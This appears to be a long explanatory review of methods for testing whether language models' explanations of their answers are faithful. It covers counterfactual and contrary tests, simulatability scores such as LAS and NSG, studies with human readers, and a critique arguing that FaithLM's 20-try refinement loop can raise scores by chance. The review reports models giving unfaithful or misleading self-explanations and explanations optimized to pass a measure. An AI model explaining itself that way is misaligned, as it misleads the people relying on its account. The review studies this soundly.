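A test of faithfulness can be checked by running it on explanations deliberately made faithful or unfaithful. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) did a simple version of this in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, for a test similar to the contrary test. Their target classified a sentence about a picture as true, false or impossible to tell. Their test rewrites the sentence according to the explanation, whereas the contrary test adds a statement to the input.

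Suppose the picture shows a man swimming and the target rejects the sentence "A man is running" with the explanation that swimming is not running. The test replaces "running" with "swimming". If the explanation is faithful, the target should accept the new sentence, and the score depends on how close the target's probabilities come to that result. The method assumes that the stated reason is enough by itself to explain the answer.

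Because this test doesn't plant a false premise, a target's tendency to accept false premises is less of a problem. But a target that is good at describing pictures will accept "A man is swimming" regardless of why it rejected the first sentence. The rewriting can also go wrong. In an example from Sia and colleagues, a naive swap combines a sentence about a boy being outside with the explanation that tire swings are usually installed outside, and produces "the boy is a tire swing".

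To check their score, Sia and colleagues gave the explainer only one of its three inputs (the sentence, the picture or the target's answer). Explanations written with all three inputs scored 0.126 on average, and those written from one input scored lower, as they should, at between −0.245 and −0.055. This is a fairly easy check, though, because an explanation written without seeing the picture is likely to be bad in obvious ways. The difficult cases are fluent explanations that give a sensible but wrong reason.

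Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by editing the facts stored in models. For example, they edited one model to identify Rihanna as a researcher and another to identify her as a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is equally fluent for both models but faithful only to the first. For that model, a good test should score it higher than the explanation that she is a lawyer. They measured the fraction of such pairs that each test ranked correctly, where guessing would give 0.50.

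Seven tests were run on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with four kinds of task. No test scored above 0.50 in every measurement. The most reliable one, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly better than chance in 5 of 8 measurements.

The test most similar to the contrary test is Adding Mistakes, which puts errors into the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and counts a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava scored it by how much the model's probabilities changed and, for Qwen, also by whether the answer changed.

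| Task | Qwen, probabilities | Gemma, probabilities | Qwen, flips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.074 |
| Analogies | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.082 |
| Counting objects | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.150 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 0.440 | 0.550 | 0.085 |

The eight results based on probabilities average 0.51, about what guessing would give. The figures for flips are very low, but ties probably explain most of the misses. The faithful explanation had to score strictly higher, so a pair in which both answers flipped, or neither did, counted as a miss. These ties are a good reason to prefer probabilities to flips when they are available from the target.

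The study has limits. In most experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited a model by stating the new fact in its prompt, and on the analogy task these edits often seem to have failed. Both main models are small. The Adding Mistakes test and three others did not clearly do better on versions of Qwen with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but those models are also well behind current ones.

Different tests of faithfulness also give conflicting results. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) looked at reasoning that one test had flagged as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint planted in the prompt. For some models, more than half of the flagged reasoning was faithful by other tests. Sun adds that conclusions about faithfulness can change with the task and the model.

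Zaman and Srivastava did not include FaithLM's score, but their Rihanna example suggests how it might fail. A natural contrary of "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is "Rihanna is a singer, not a researcher", and one for the explanation about a lawyer is "Rihanna is a singer, not a lawyer". Both contraries say that she is a singer, so either would probably change the first model's answer to yes, and the two explanations would then get the same score.

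## Scoring an explanation by what it lets a reader predict

The contrary test changes the target's input, so its result depends partly on how the target reacts to the inserted text. A simulatability test gives the explanation to a predictor instead. The predictor guesses how the target will respond to a related input, first without the explanation and then with it. If the guesses improve, the explanation probably contained useful information about the target.

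Suppose the related input in the landlord example is a message about a squeaking door, and the target labels it urgent because it contains the word "today". A predictor who has seen only the message about the ceiling and its label will probably guess "routine", since a squeaking door is harmless. After reading "The model reacted to the word *today*", the predictor will correctly switch to "urgent". The explanation about wiring and plaster is more convincing, but a predictor who read it would still guess "routine".

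The predictor's guess counts as correct if it matches the target model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. The researcher repeats the test on many inputs and compares the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations.

### Label leakage

In early versions of the test, the predictor had to guess the target's answer to the same input the explanation was about. An explanation could succeed by giving away the answer, a problem known as label leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what marathon runners risk if they push themselves too hard. One of the answer options was "exhaustion", and the explanation was that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted.

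The researchers estimated that about 85% of the human-written explanations in a set of commonsense questions leaked the answer, as did 97% in a set of sentence pairs. Discarding these explanations would have left very little to test, so the researchers kept them but analysed them separately.

For each explanation, their predictor (a small language model) guesses from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both together. If it guesses correctly from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then work out the average gain in each group, meaning accuracy with both texts minus accuracy with the input alone. The leakage-adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight:

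LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak, and accuracy on those rises from 70% to 98%. On the other 100 it falls from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 24.2 percentage points, but the adjusted score is only (28 − 10)/2 = 9. (These figures are invented.)

The adjustment made a large difference. The predictor correctly guessed 92% of one model's answers to the commonsense questions using the model's explanations, and 90% of people's answers using theirs. After adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the people's scored 14.7.

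The method limits the effect of leakage but does not remove it. Within the leaking group, the predictor can still get the answer directly from the explanation, so the gain there mostly reflects how hard the answer was to guess from the input alone. If the non-leaking group is small, a few cases can shift the half of the score that comes from it.

Leakage also seems to influence how people rate explanations. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of explanation quality and found that the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

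### Precision and generality

A more direct remedy is to ask the predictor about different inputs. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, GPT-4 said it isn't.

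Chen and colleagues had language models write ten such follow-up questions for each explanation in a set of yes-or-no questions. Human annotators then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. The follow-ups without an implied answer dropped out, and the rest gave two measures:

- Precision is the share of the remaining follow-ups on which the target gives the implied answer. If an explanation implies answers to six of the ten questions and the target gives five of those answers, its precision is 5/6, or 0.83.
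- Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of the remaining follow-ups. "Humans do not eat meat" has implications for a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork", so it is more general.

In the study, how much an explanation covered was almost unrelated to how accurate it was, so a researcher needs to measure both. An explanation can cover a lot and be wrong about most of it, or be accurate but cover very little.

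Precision on the yes-or-no questions was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. These figures are hard to interpret because there is no baseline without explanations. A predictor who ignored the explanation and answered the follow-up questions correctly might have matched GPT-4 about as often.

The measure does detect very bad explanations. When the researchers made the models argue for the answer they had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%. But precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02, compared with 0.38 between raters). Training a model to write explanations that people like would therefore probably not make the explanations more precise.

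### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues measure accuracy without explanations as well, so the simplest score is the difference:

gain = *A*(with) − *A*(without)

where *A* is the share of guesses that match the target's answers. This difference depends on how much room there was for improvement. A predictor that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, however good the explanations are, while one that is right 60% of the time can gain 40. The largest possible gain is 1 − *A*(without), and dividing by it gives the Normalized Simulatability Gain:

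NSG = (*A*(with) − *A*(without)) / (1 − *A*(without))

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. Out of 100 guesses, 30 were wrong without the explanations and 21 were wrong with them, a net reduction in errors of 30%. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score means the predictor did better without the explanations.

NSG becomes unstable when the predictor is already very accurate without the explanation. An error of one percentage point in measuring *A*(with) shifts NSG by 0.03 if that baseline accuracy is 70%, but by 0.20 if it is 95%.

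The researchers applied the measure to 18 models, each explaining its own answers. Six of their seven datasets contained short descriptions of people, such as patients who might have heart disease or employees who might leave their jobs. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 question pairs, each with an original question and a counterfactual one. Five models acted as predictors. The table shows the results for six of the 18 models.

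| Target | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

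Across all 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so even the best model's explanations left almost two thirds of the errors uncorrected. Very small models did worst, but above a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage, and Gemma 3 4B scored highest.

NSG varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. It was 43% for the diabetes records but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30%, meaning its explanations made predictions of its decisions less accurate.

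Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the target. "Misleading" is a little strong, because the definition doesn't require any of the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of the cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

Part of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the target's answer to change too often. When the answer had stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for predictors with one. Mayne and colleagues see this as a further benefit of explanations, although any sensible text might have some of the same effect. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped almost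 as much as the target's own.

Scores also depend on the predictor. Reading explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 0.34, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 0.23. NSG divides the gain by the room for improvement, but this did not make the two predictors' scores comparable, so a comparison between explainers is fair only if they were scored with the same predictors.

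### When the target is inconsistent

Many targets give different answers when asked the same question twice, and no explanation can help predict a random change. If a target gives its usual answer 90% of the time, even a predictor who knows every usual answer will be right only 90% of the time. If accuracy without explanations is 70%, the highest possible NSG is (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.67.

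Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling for two targets by asking them the counterfactual questions repeatedly. The ceiling was 78% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 36%, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 35%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for some but not most of the shortfall.

Small changes in wording may cause similar trouble. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models can react to differences in spacing, capital letters and punctuation, and that tests of faithfulness rarely measure this separately. A test could do so by including counterfactual inputs that differ from the original only in these details. If the target's answer changes on many of them, a low score doesn't necessarily mean the explanations were bad.

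### Choosing the counterfactual inputs

A poor choice of counterfactual inputs can spoil the test, and Mayne and colleagues describe several ways this happens in earlier work.

Changing one detail at a time is often not enough to test an explanation. For example, a target model might mark a repair request as urgent only if it mentions water and contains the word "today". If the original request has neither, adding just one leaves the answer at "routine". An explanation that left out the combination would pass every single-change test, and only an input with both changes would reveal the omission.

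Automatic edits can also produce inputs that make no sense, and a model's responses to these are weak evidence of how it treats realistic ones. When the researchers tried an earlier method on their own data, it changed a patient's age from her sixties to 30 to 39 but kept the statement that she had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Another edit promoted an employee to an executive position but left the salary below $3,000 a month.

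If a new input differs too much from the original, it tests knowledge that the explanation never covered. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from Chen and colleagues in which the target model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The predictor would need the target model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't give, so a wrong guess is no evidence against the explanation.

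To avoid these problems, Mayne and colleagues took their counterfactual inputs from real records in the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. They built the moral dilemmas separately. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, NSG fell steadily as they raised the limit on differing features from one to three and then five.

This approach needs a table of similar cases, which a landlord with a folder of messages does not have. For ordinary text, the researchers had a strong model edit questions about social bias and told it to keep them possible. On the edited questions, NSG was 9% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B. I can't tell how much of the drop came from the editing, because scores were also low on the moral dilemmas, which were not edited this way.

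### People and models as predictors

Most of these results come from models acting as predictors, because using people is slow and expensive. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They made seven sets of follow-ups to yes-or-no questions. Language models wrote three of the sets freely, and the other four came from specific kinds of edit, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

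Two models predicted the targets' answers. On average, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. The two models also gained most on different kinds of follow-up questions. An explainer could therefore look better or worse depending on who wrote the follow-up questions and which model predicted the answers.

The 28 human participants gained much less when they tried to predict GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of about 14 answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Even so, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

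The participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a detail that sounded relevant but did not affect the target's answer.

The models were also poor substitutes for these participants, matching their yes-or-no guesses only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. But those annotators had passed a qualification test, and they only had to decide what an explanation implied, which is a narrower task. A gain measured with models as the predictors is therefore at best weak evidence that ordinary readers would gain too.

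### Importance scores and self-written reasons

The test can compare very different kinds of explanation because it judges them all by whether they improve the same guesses. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. Three small models answered both questions in each pair, and GPT-5 mini tried to predict the second answer using an explanation of the first.

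Some explanations put importance scores into words. To produce them, a separate technique changed parts of the passage, measured the effect on the target's answer, and inserted the most important sentence or word into a fixed template. The targets wrote other explanations themselves, either giving a reason after answering or reasoning step by step before answering. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

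| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Importance scores rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Target's own reason, given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Target's step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

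Single words were useless, probably because they lacked context. Rewriting the evidence as fluent prose also removed most of the benefit of quoting a whole sentence. Hong and Roth take this as evidence that information matters more than style. The rewriter had to produce one concise sentence, so it may have left out details that the predictor needed.

The large gains from step-by-step reasoning overstate how much it explains about the particular model that wrote it. When the predictor used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the gain still averaged 18.2 points. Much of the reasoning's value therefore came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent model.

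Leakage can also return when two questions share a passage. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the reasoning the predictor saw, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The predictor could guess from this that the target would decline to answer, even with no insight into how the target worked.

In the table, the reason given after the answer is the closest match to an outside explainer's explanation, and it added only 3 to 5 points.

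### Is the stated reason enough?

An explanation can name something that mattered and still leave out most of what determined the answer. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests this by having models name the three features that mattered most to their decision. A feature counts as necessary if removing it changes the output, and as sufficient if the output stays the same when the researchers keep that feature and remove the other changeable information. The models' rankings only partly matched either measure, and their top three did not reliably include the three strongest features.

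This works for a fixed list of features but not for free text, where it is unclear what to keep and what to vary. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) proposes a measure called SCSuff (self-consistent sufficiency), in which the model receives its own explanation and writes alternative inputs that fit it. If an explanation is sufficient, meaning that it contains everything that mattered, knowing the rest of the input should add little to a reader's ability to predict the output.

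In the landlord example, the target would write new repair requests that fit the explanation that a leak through a ceiling can reach the wiring. If it labelled some of them urgent and others routine, a ceiling leak could not be the whole reason.

Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which inputs one considers. If every tenant who reports a leak also writes "today", a leak is enough to predict "urgent" among those tenants' messages, although leaks don't affect the target's decisions. Nguyen and colleagues prove that sufficiency can change with the range of inputs, and argue that anyone testing for it should state the range they use. SCSuff uses the model's own estimates of which inputs are likely. This removes the need to write counterfactual inputs by hand, but a model with poor estimates for repair requests might produce messages that no tenant would send.

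The researchers found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy. They could use the model's internal activity to predict which explanations would score very high or very low. That might eventually help developers find bad explanations.

### Do readers make better decisions?

People usually want an explanation because they have something to decide, such as whether to trust a forecast. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written explanations help with such decisions. The model being explained was a conventional statistical model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned its SHAP scores into 120 short explanations covering 60 weeks, using a method that had scored highly for quality in an earlier study. The same two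 language models then acted as the readers.

The readers made 2,730 judgments in five experiments. They always had the forecast and its inputs, and in the comparisons below they also had the SHAP scores.

| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, in a second experiment with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
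| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast made from normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast made from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but explanations could still be useful. With only 60 weeks, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The readers also already had the numbers that the explanations put into words, and estimating a forecast's error is a strange use for an explanation of how the model made it. The third row is the closest to a simulatability test, and its gain corresponds to an NSG of about 0.10.

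The placebo was an explanation of a different week's forecast. Readers given the placebo were right 45.8% of the time. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.90 with the placebo, 3.95 with the real explanation and 3.81 with no explanation. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content. But the differences are tiny, and the one between the placebo and no explanation was not quite statistically significant.

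The last row shows the strongest result. The researchers had altered the record of previous weeks' electricity use, making it too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season, so that the forecasts were badly wrong. The explanations described the resulting SHAP scores as if nothing were wrong, and readers caught only half as many bad forecasts. These explanations accurately described what the forecasting model had done, so faithfulness alone did not protect readers. Lukassen and colleagues suggest calculating a separate warning about unusual inputs and showing it before the explanation, but they have not tested this.

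Experiments with people suggest something similar. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. Recommendations from a language model improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made the evaluators follow the recommendations more often and made them less likely to challenge bad advice, but it did not improve their decisions further.

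Explanations may also discourage people from checking. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) studied people who could click on the sources behind a model's answer. When the answer was wrong, those who clicked rated its justification at 4.08 on average, compared with 4.87 for those who didn't. When it was right, the averages were closer, at 5.04 and 5.29. Clicking may have lowered the ratings, or people may have clicked because they already had doubts. The researchers suggest placing the sources above the explanation, so that readers see them before the explanation can persuade them not to check.

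## Refining an explanation from its past scores

FaithLM uses the contrary test to improve explanations as well as to grade them. If the contrary explanation doesn't change the target's answer, the explainer receives its failed attempt and the score, then tries again on the same decision. Neither model is retrained, so anything the explainer learns about the target must come from the explainer's prompt. Scores rose considerably in the published experiments, but the rise is hard to interpret because the explainer had up to 20 tries at a test that an explanation can pass by accident.

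### The loop, step by step

The algorithm handles one decision at a time.

1. The target answers the question *X* with *Y*. The explainer reads both, along with the explanation trigger prompt, and writes a first explanation, *E*₁.
2. A language model writes the contrary of *E*₁. The target answers again with the contrary in front of the question, which gives the fidelity score *S*₁ (1 for a flip and 0 otherwise).
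3. The pair (*E*₁, *S*₁) goes into the trajectory, *T*, which is the list of all attempts so far.
4. If the answer flipped, the loop stops and returns *E*₁.
5. If not, the explainer reads the trajectory and writes *E*₂, under an instruction to beat the earlier scores. *E*₂ then goes through steps 2 to 4, and so on for at most 20 steps.

In the landlord example, the loop might start with the explanation about wiring and plaster. Given the contrary claim, that a ceiling leak can't harm wiring or plaster, the target still answers "urgent" because it is reacting to the word "today". The explanation scores 0, and the explainer tries a different reason. The loop works best in cases like this, where each failure counts against one hypothesis and the explainer moves on to others.

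Suppose the second attempt is the true explanation, that the target reacted to the word "today". Its contrary probably leaves the answer unchanged too, since the word is still in the message, so the explainer drops the correct explanation. On the fifth attempt, it writes that the target saw the message as a real emergency. The contrary, "This message is not a real emergency", is almost an instruction to change the answer. If the target switches to "routine", the loop stops and returns the fifth explanation with a perfect score.

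### What the explainer sees

From the second attempt on, the explainer receives a trajectory prompt. The prompt introduces a set of possible explanations for the question and answer, each with a score from 0 to 1, and then lists the earlier attempts. In *FaithLM*'s sample prompt, the target had answered "farmland" to a question about apple trees.

| Earlier attempt, in paraphrase | Score |
|---|---|
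| The model answered "farmland" because apple trees are likely to be abundant there. | 0.0 |
| The model answered "farmland" because apple trees need open space and fertile soil, which farmland commonly has. | 1.0 |

The prompt ends by requesting a new text, and it defines a good output as one that scores higher than the previous text and a bad output as one that scores lower. It also repeats the earlier ban on answering the question or suggesting a better answer, and adds a ban on repeating the question and answer. Both sample explanations break the new rule by repeating "farmland".

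The second explanation reads better, since the first barely does more than restate the answer. It is less clear why their scores differ. A natural contrary of the first would be "Apple trees are rarely found on farmland", which seems at least as likely to flip the answer as a denial that apple trees need fertile soil. Neither the sample nor the prompt includes the contraries or the target's second answers, so the explainer can't tell whether an attempt failed because the target had a different reason or because the contrary was badly written.

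The prompt also misdescribes the score to the explainer. It defines the score as "how relative the texts are toward the given question and answer", where "relative" presumably means relevant, but the actual score depends on whether the target changes its answer. An explainer that follows this definition will optimize for relevance, which may make its explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. An accurate description might cause a different problem, because an explainer told that the score depends on answer changes could produce texts whose opposites reveal another answer. FaithLM's separate prompt for refining trigger prompts does describe the score as a flip rate.

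If the score is always 1 or 0 and the loop stops at the first 1, every explanation the explainer sees in the trajectory must have scored 0. The instruction to "write something that scores higher" then amounts to "write something different". The apple-tree sample, which has a score of 1.0, must then be either an illustration or the product of a run that continued after a flip. Scores based on the target's probabilities would be more useful, because the explainer could see which failed attempts had come closer.

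### The published results

The experiments in the 2024 version are now mostly of historical interest. The targets were Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, two small models from 2023, and the explainers were GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-2. All four are far behind current models. The researchers used the first 500 questions of ECQA, to limit costs, as well as 500 COPA questions and 300 items from TriviaQA-Long, a reading-comprehension set. (The captions under some printed examples have Claude-2 as the target and Vicuna or Phi as the explainer, probably by mistake.)

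They compared the loop with two baselines. SelfExp prompts a model once for an explanation, and Self-consistency uses a model's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation. After 20 steps, FaithLM scored higher than both on all three datasets, and its scores had levelled off.

In an additional test on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, FaithLM reached a fidelity of 0.9565, compared with 0.6956 for SelfExp and 0.4715 for Self-consistency. This means FaithLM's explanations passed the contrary test for about 96% of the target model's answers, while SelfExp's passed for about 70%.

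The researchers also varied the explainer's temperature and its top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable words. With GPT-3.5-Turbo explaining Vicuna-7B, they tried 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for each. Low values gave worse results, which they attribute to less exploration, and they used 0.9 for both in the main experiments. Their explanation is reasonable, but more varied guesses would also help if the explainer were guessing blindly.

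The paper lists about 3 seconds and $0.01 for ECQA and COPA with GPT-3.5, and about 5 seconds and $0.04 for TriviaQA-Long, whose passages are longer. It doesn't say whether these figures cover a whole loop or one step. Each step needs one call to the explainer, one to the contrary writer and one to the target, so a full run of 20 steps takes about 60 calls. Most of these have to wait for the previous one, so 3 seconds sounds more like the time for a single step. If so, a full run would take about a minute and cost $0.20, or $0.80 for a TriviaQA-Long item. The largest memory figure, 59 GB, is also odd, because it exceeds the capacity of the single 46 GB graphics card that the paper lists. The costs are probably best treated as rough, and prices have changed since.

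The 2026 version of *FaithLM*, published in March at the computational linguistics conference EACL, keeps the refinement loop. Its abstract reports consistent gains on three datasets with several language models, and accurately describes the purpose of the refinement as "to maximize the measured score". Other research has moved towards refining explanations through comments. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, models criticise and rewrite their own explanations.

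### Twenty attempts against one

The loop stops as soon as the answer flips, and the same flip determines the explanation's score. The baselines get one attempt at each question, while FaithLM gets up to 20 and needs only one to succeed. The researchers averaged over three repetitions, which makes the figures steadier but doesn't remove this advantage, because each repetition allows up to 20 attempts.

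Suppose that each attempt has a chance *p* of flipping the answer for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such flip in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 20, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. An explainer that learned nothing from its scores would still appear to have found a faithful explanation for about 88% of the answers. The table gives the result for other values.

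| Chance of an uninformative flip per attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 10 | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 4% | 18% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

Rates like these are plausible. In the invented controls for the contrary test, 4% of answers changed on a simple repeat and 8% changed after an unrelated falsehood. A strange sentence in the prompt may also make a small model answer at random. A random answer differs from the original half the time on COPA, which has two options, and four times out of five on ECQA, which has five.

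The attempts on a question are not independent, however. Some targets rarely change their answers to certain questions, and 20 similar explanations may lead to 20 similar contraries. Suppose that half the questions have a 20% chance of a flip per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 10%, but only 49% of the answers flip within 20 attempts. The high temperature and the instruction to beat earlier texts reduce the dependence between attempts by making them less alike.

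Luck could produce a gain as large as the one on MedMCQA. SelfExp left about 30% of the answers unflipped and FaithLM about 4%, one seventh as many. If we treat SelfExp's result as the loop's first attempt, 19 further attempts, each with an independent chance of just under 10% of flipping a remaining answer, would account for the whole difference. A loop that learned from its failures would produce the same figures, so they don't prove that luck was the cause.

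The shape of the improvement doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful either. Repeated guessing also produces a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, because the easy questions flip early and only the hard ones remain. The researchers see the levelling-off as a sign that 20 steps are enough.

### Testing whether the scores helped

The most direct control is a best-of-20 baseline. The explainer writes up to 20 explanations from the initial prompt, without seeing its earlier attempts or their scores, and stops at the first flip. This gives it as many chances as it has in the loop, so any remaining advantage of the loop must come from seeing those attempts and scores.

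Refinement with feedback can still beat this control, as research on other uses of language models shows. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model wrote reward functions, the rules that give points to a program learning a task by trial and error. On one puzzle, the program succeeded 31.2% of the time with a single attempt, 60.1% with the best of three independent attempts and 86.7% with refinement, which had the same total training budget as best-of-three. On another puzzle, best-of-three and refinement tied at 24.3%, against 15.8% for a single attempt. Comparing refinement only with single attempts would have made the whole gain on both puzzles look like an effect of feedback.

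Feedback mattered much more in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), where the language model chose both what a learning program could observe and what earned it points. On one task, 30 independent designs had an average success rate of 2.1%, while the design from a feedback loop reached 97%. Even the best of the 30 independent designs did far worse than the loop's design on all four tasks.

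For FaithLM, an intermediate control would show the explainer its earlier attempts without their scores. This would separate the benefit of seeing the scores from the benefit of not repeating earlier attempts. If every score in the trajectory is 0, hiding the scores should make almost no difference. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) describes two baselines for writing programs. One asks a model for independent solutions. The other, which resembles this control, shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring those that performed best.

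A retest would take less work than either control. After the loop ends, the researcher has a model write a new contrary for each successful explanation and asks the target the question again. Suppose there are 200 questions and each attempt has a 10% chance of a lucky flip. About 176 explanations would pass during the loop by chance, but only about 18 of those would pass the retest. If most of the 176 passed again, chance could not be the main reason for their scores.

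A retest can't detect an explanation that passes reliably for the wrong reason. For example, the explanation that the target saw the tenant's message as a real emergency might pass every time because its contrary always hints at the answer "routine". The best-of-20 comparison has the same limit. A flipped answer is only indirect evidence that an explanation is faithful, so a loop that beats best-of-20 may just be better at producing flips. In the reward experiments, by contrast, a program that completes its puzzle has done what the researchers wanted, however the language model found the reward function.

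### A measure the loop never sees

To find out whether refinement makes explanations more faithful, a researcher needs a second measure that the refinement loop doesn't use. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of measure can matter in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Like FaithLM, they selected texts by a faithfulness score, but they worked with the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering, and they changed the models' weights.

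Three small models each wrote several pieces of reasoning for every question. The researchers used one measure of faithfulness to pick the most and least faithful pieces. They trained each model either to imitate the most faithful piece or to prefer it to the least faithful one, and then scored the model's new reasoning on the other measures.

Four of the measures alter the reasoning and check how the answer changes. Training on one of these four raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA (science questions) and 51 of 72 on LogiQA (logic questions). About 36 of 72 would rise by chance if the measures were unrelated, so they do seem to be related, but a gain on one is weak evidence of a gain on another.

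The results for Adding Mistakes matter most here because it resembles the contrary test. Training on it improved the other three measures in only 7 of 18 comparisons on OpenBookQA, but in 14 of 18 on LogiQA. It also lowered the score on the paraphrasing test, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the reasoning is reworded, in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two tests may conflict, since Adding Mistakes gives higher scores to answers that change easily and the paraphrasing test to those that don't.

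They also examined how training changed the texts. Before training, one model chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health, but its reasoning cast doubt on the trip's health benefits. After training, the reasoning linked the spa to rest, and rest to health. Most of the gains that appeared on several measures came from this kind of closer agreement between reasoning and answer. FaithLM's loop could raise its scores in a similar way, by finding texts that support the answer more strongly. The opposites of those texts would then count more strongly against the answer, even if the explainer had learned nothing about the target's reasons.

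A fifth measure tests whether the answer changes when the knowledge behind a reasoning step is removed from the model's weights. Training on it carried over to other measures more consistently, improving those that don't alter the weights in 24 of 30 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. An outside explainer usually can't access the weights, so this measure is mainly an option for developers or for tests on open models.

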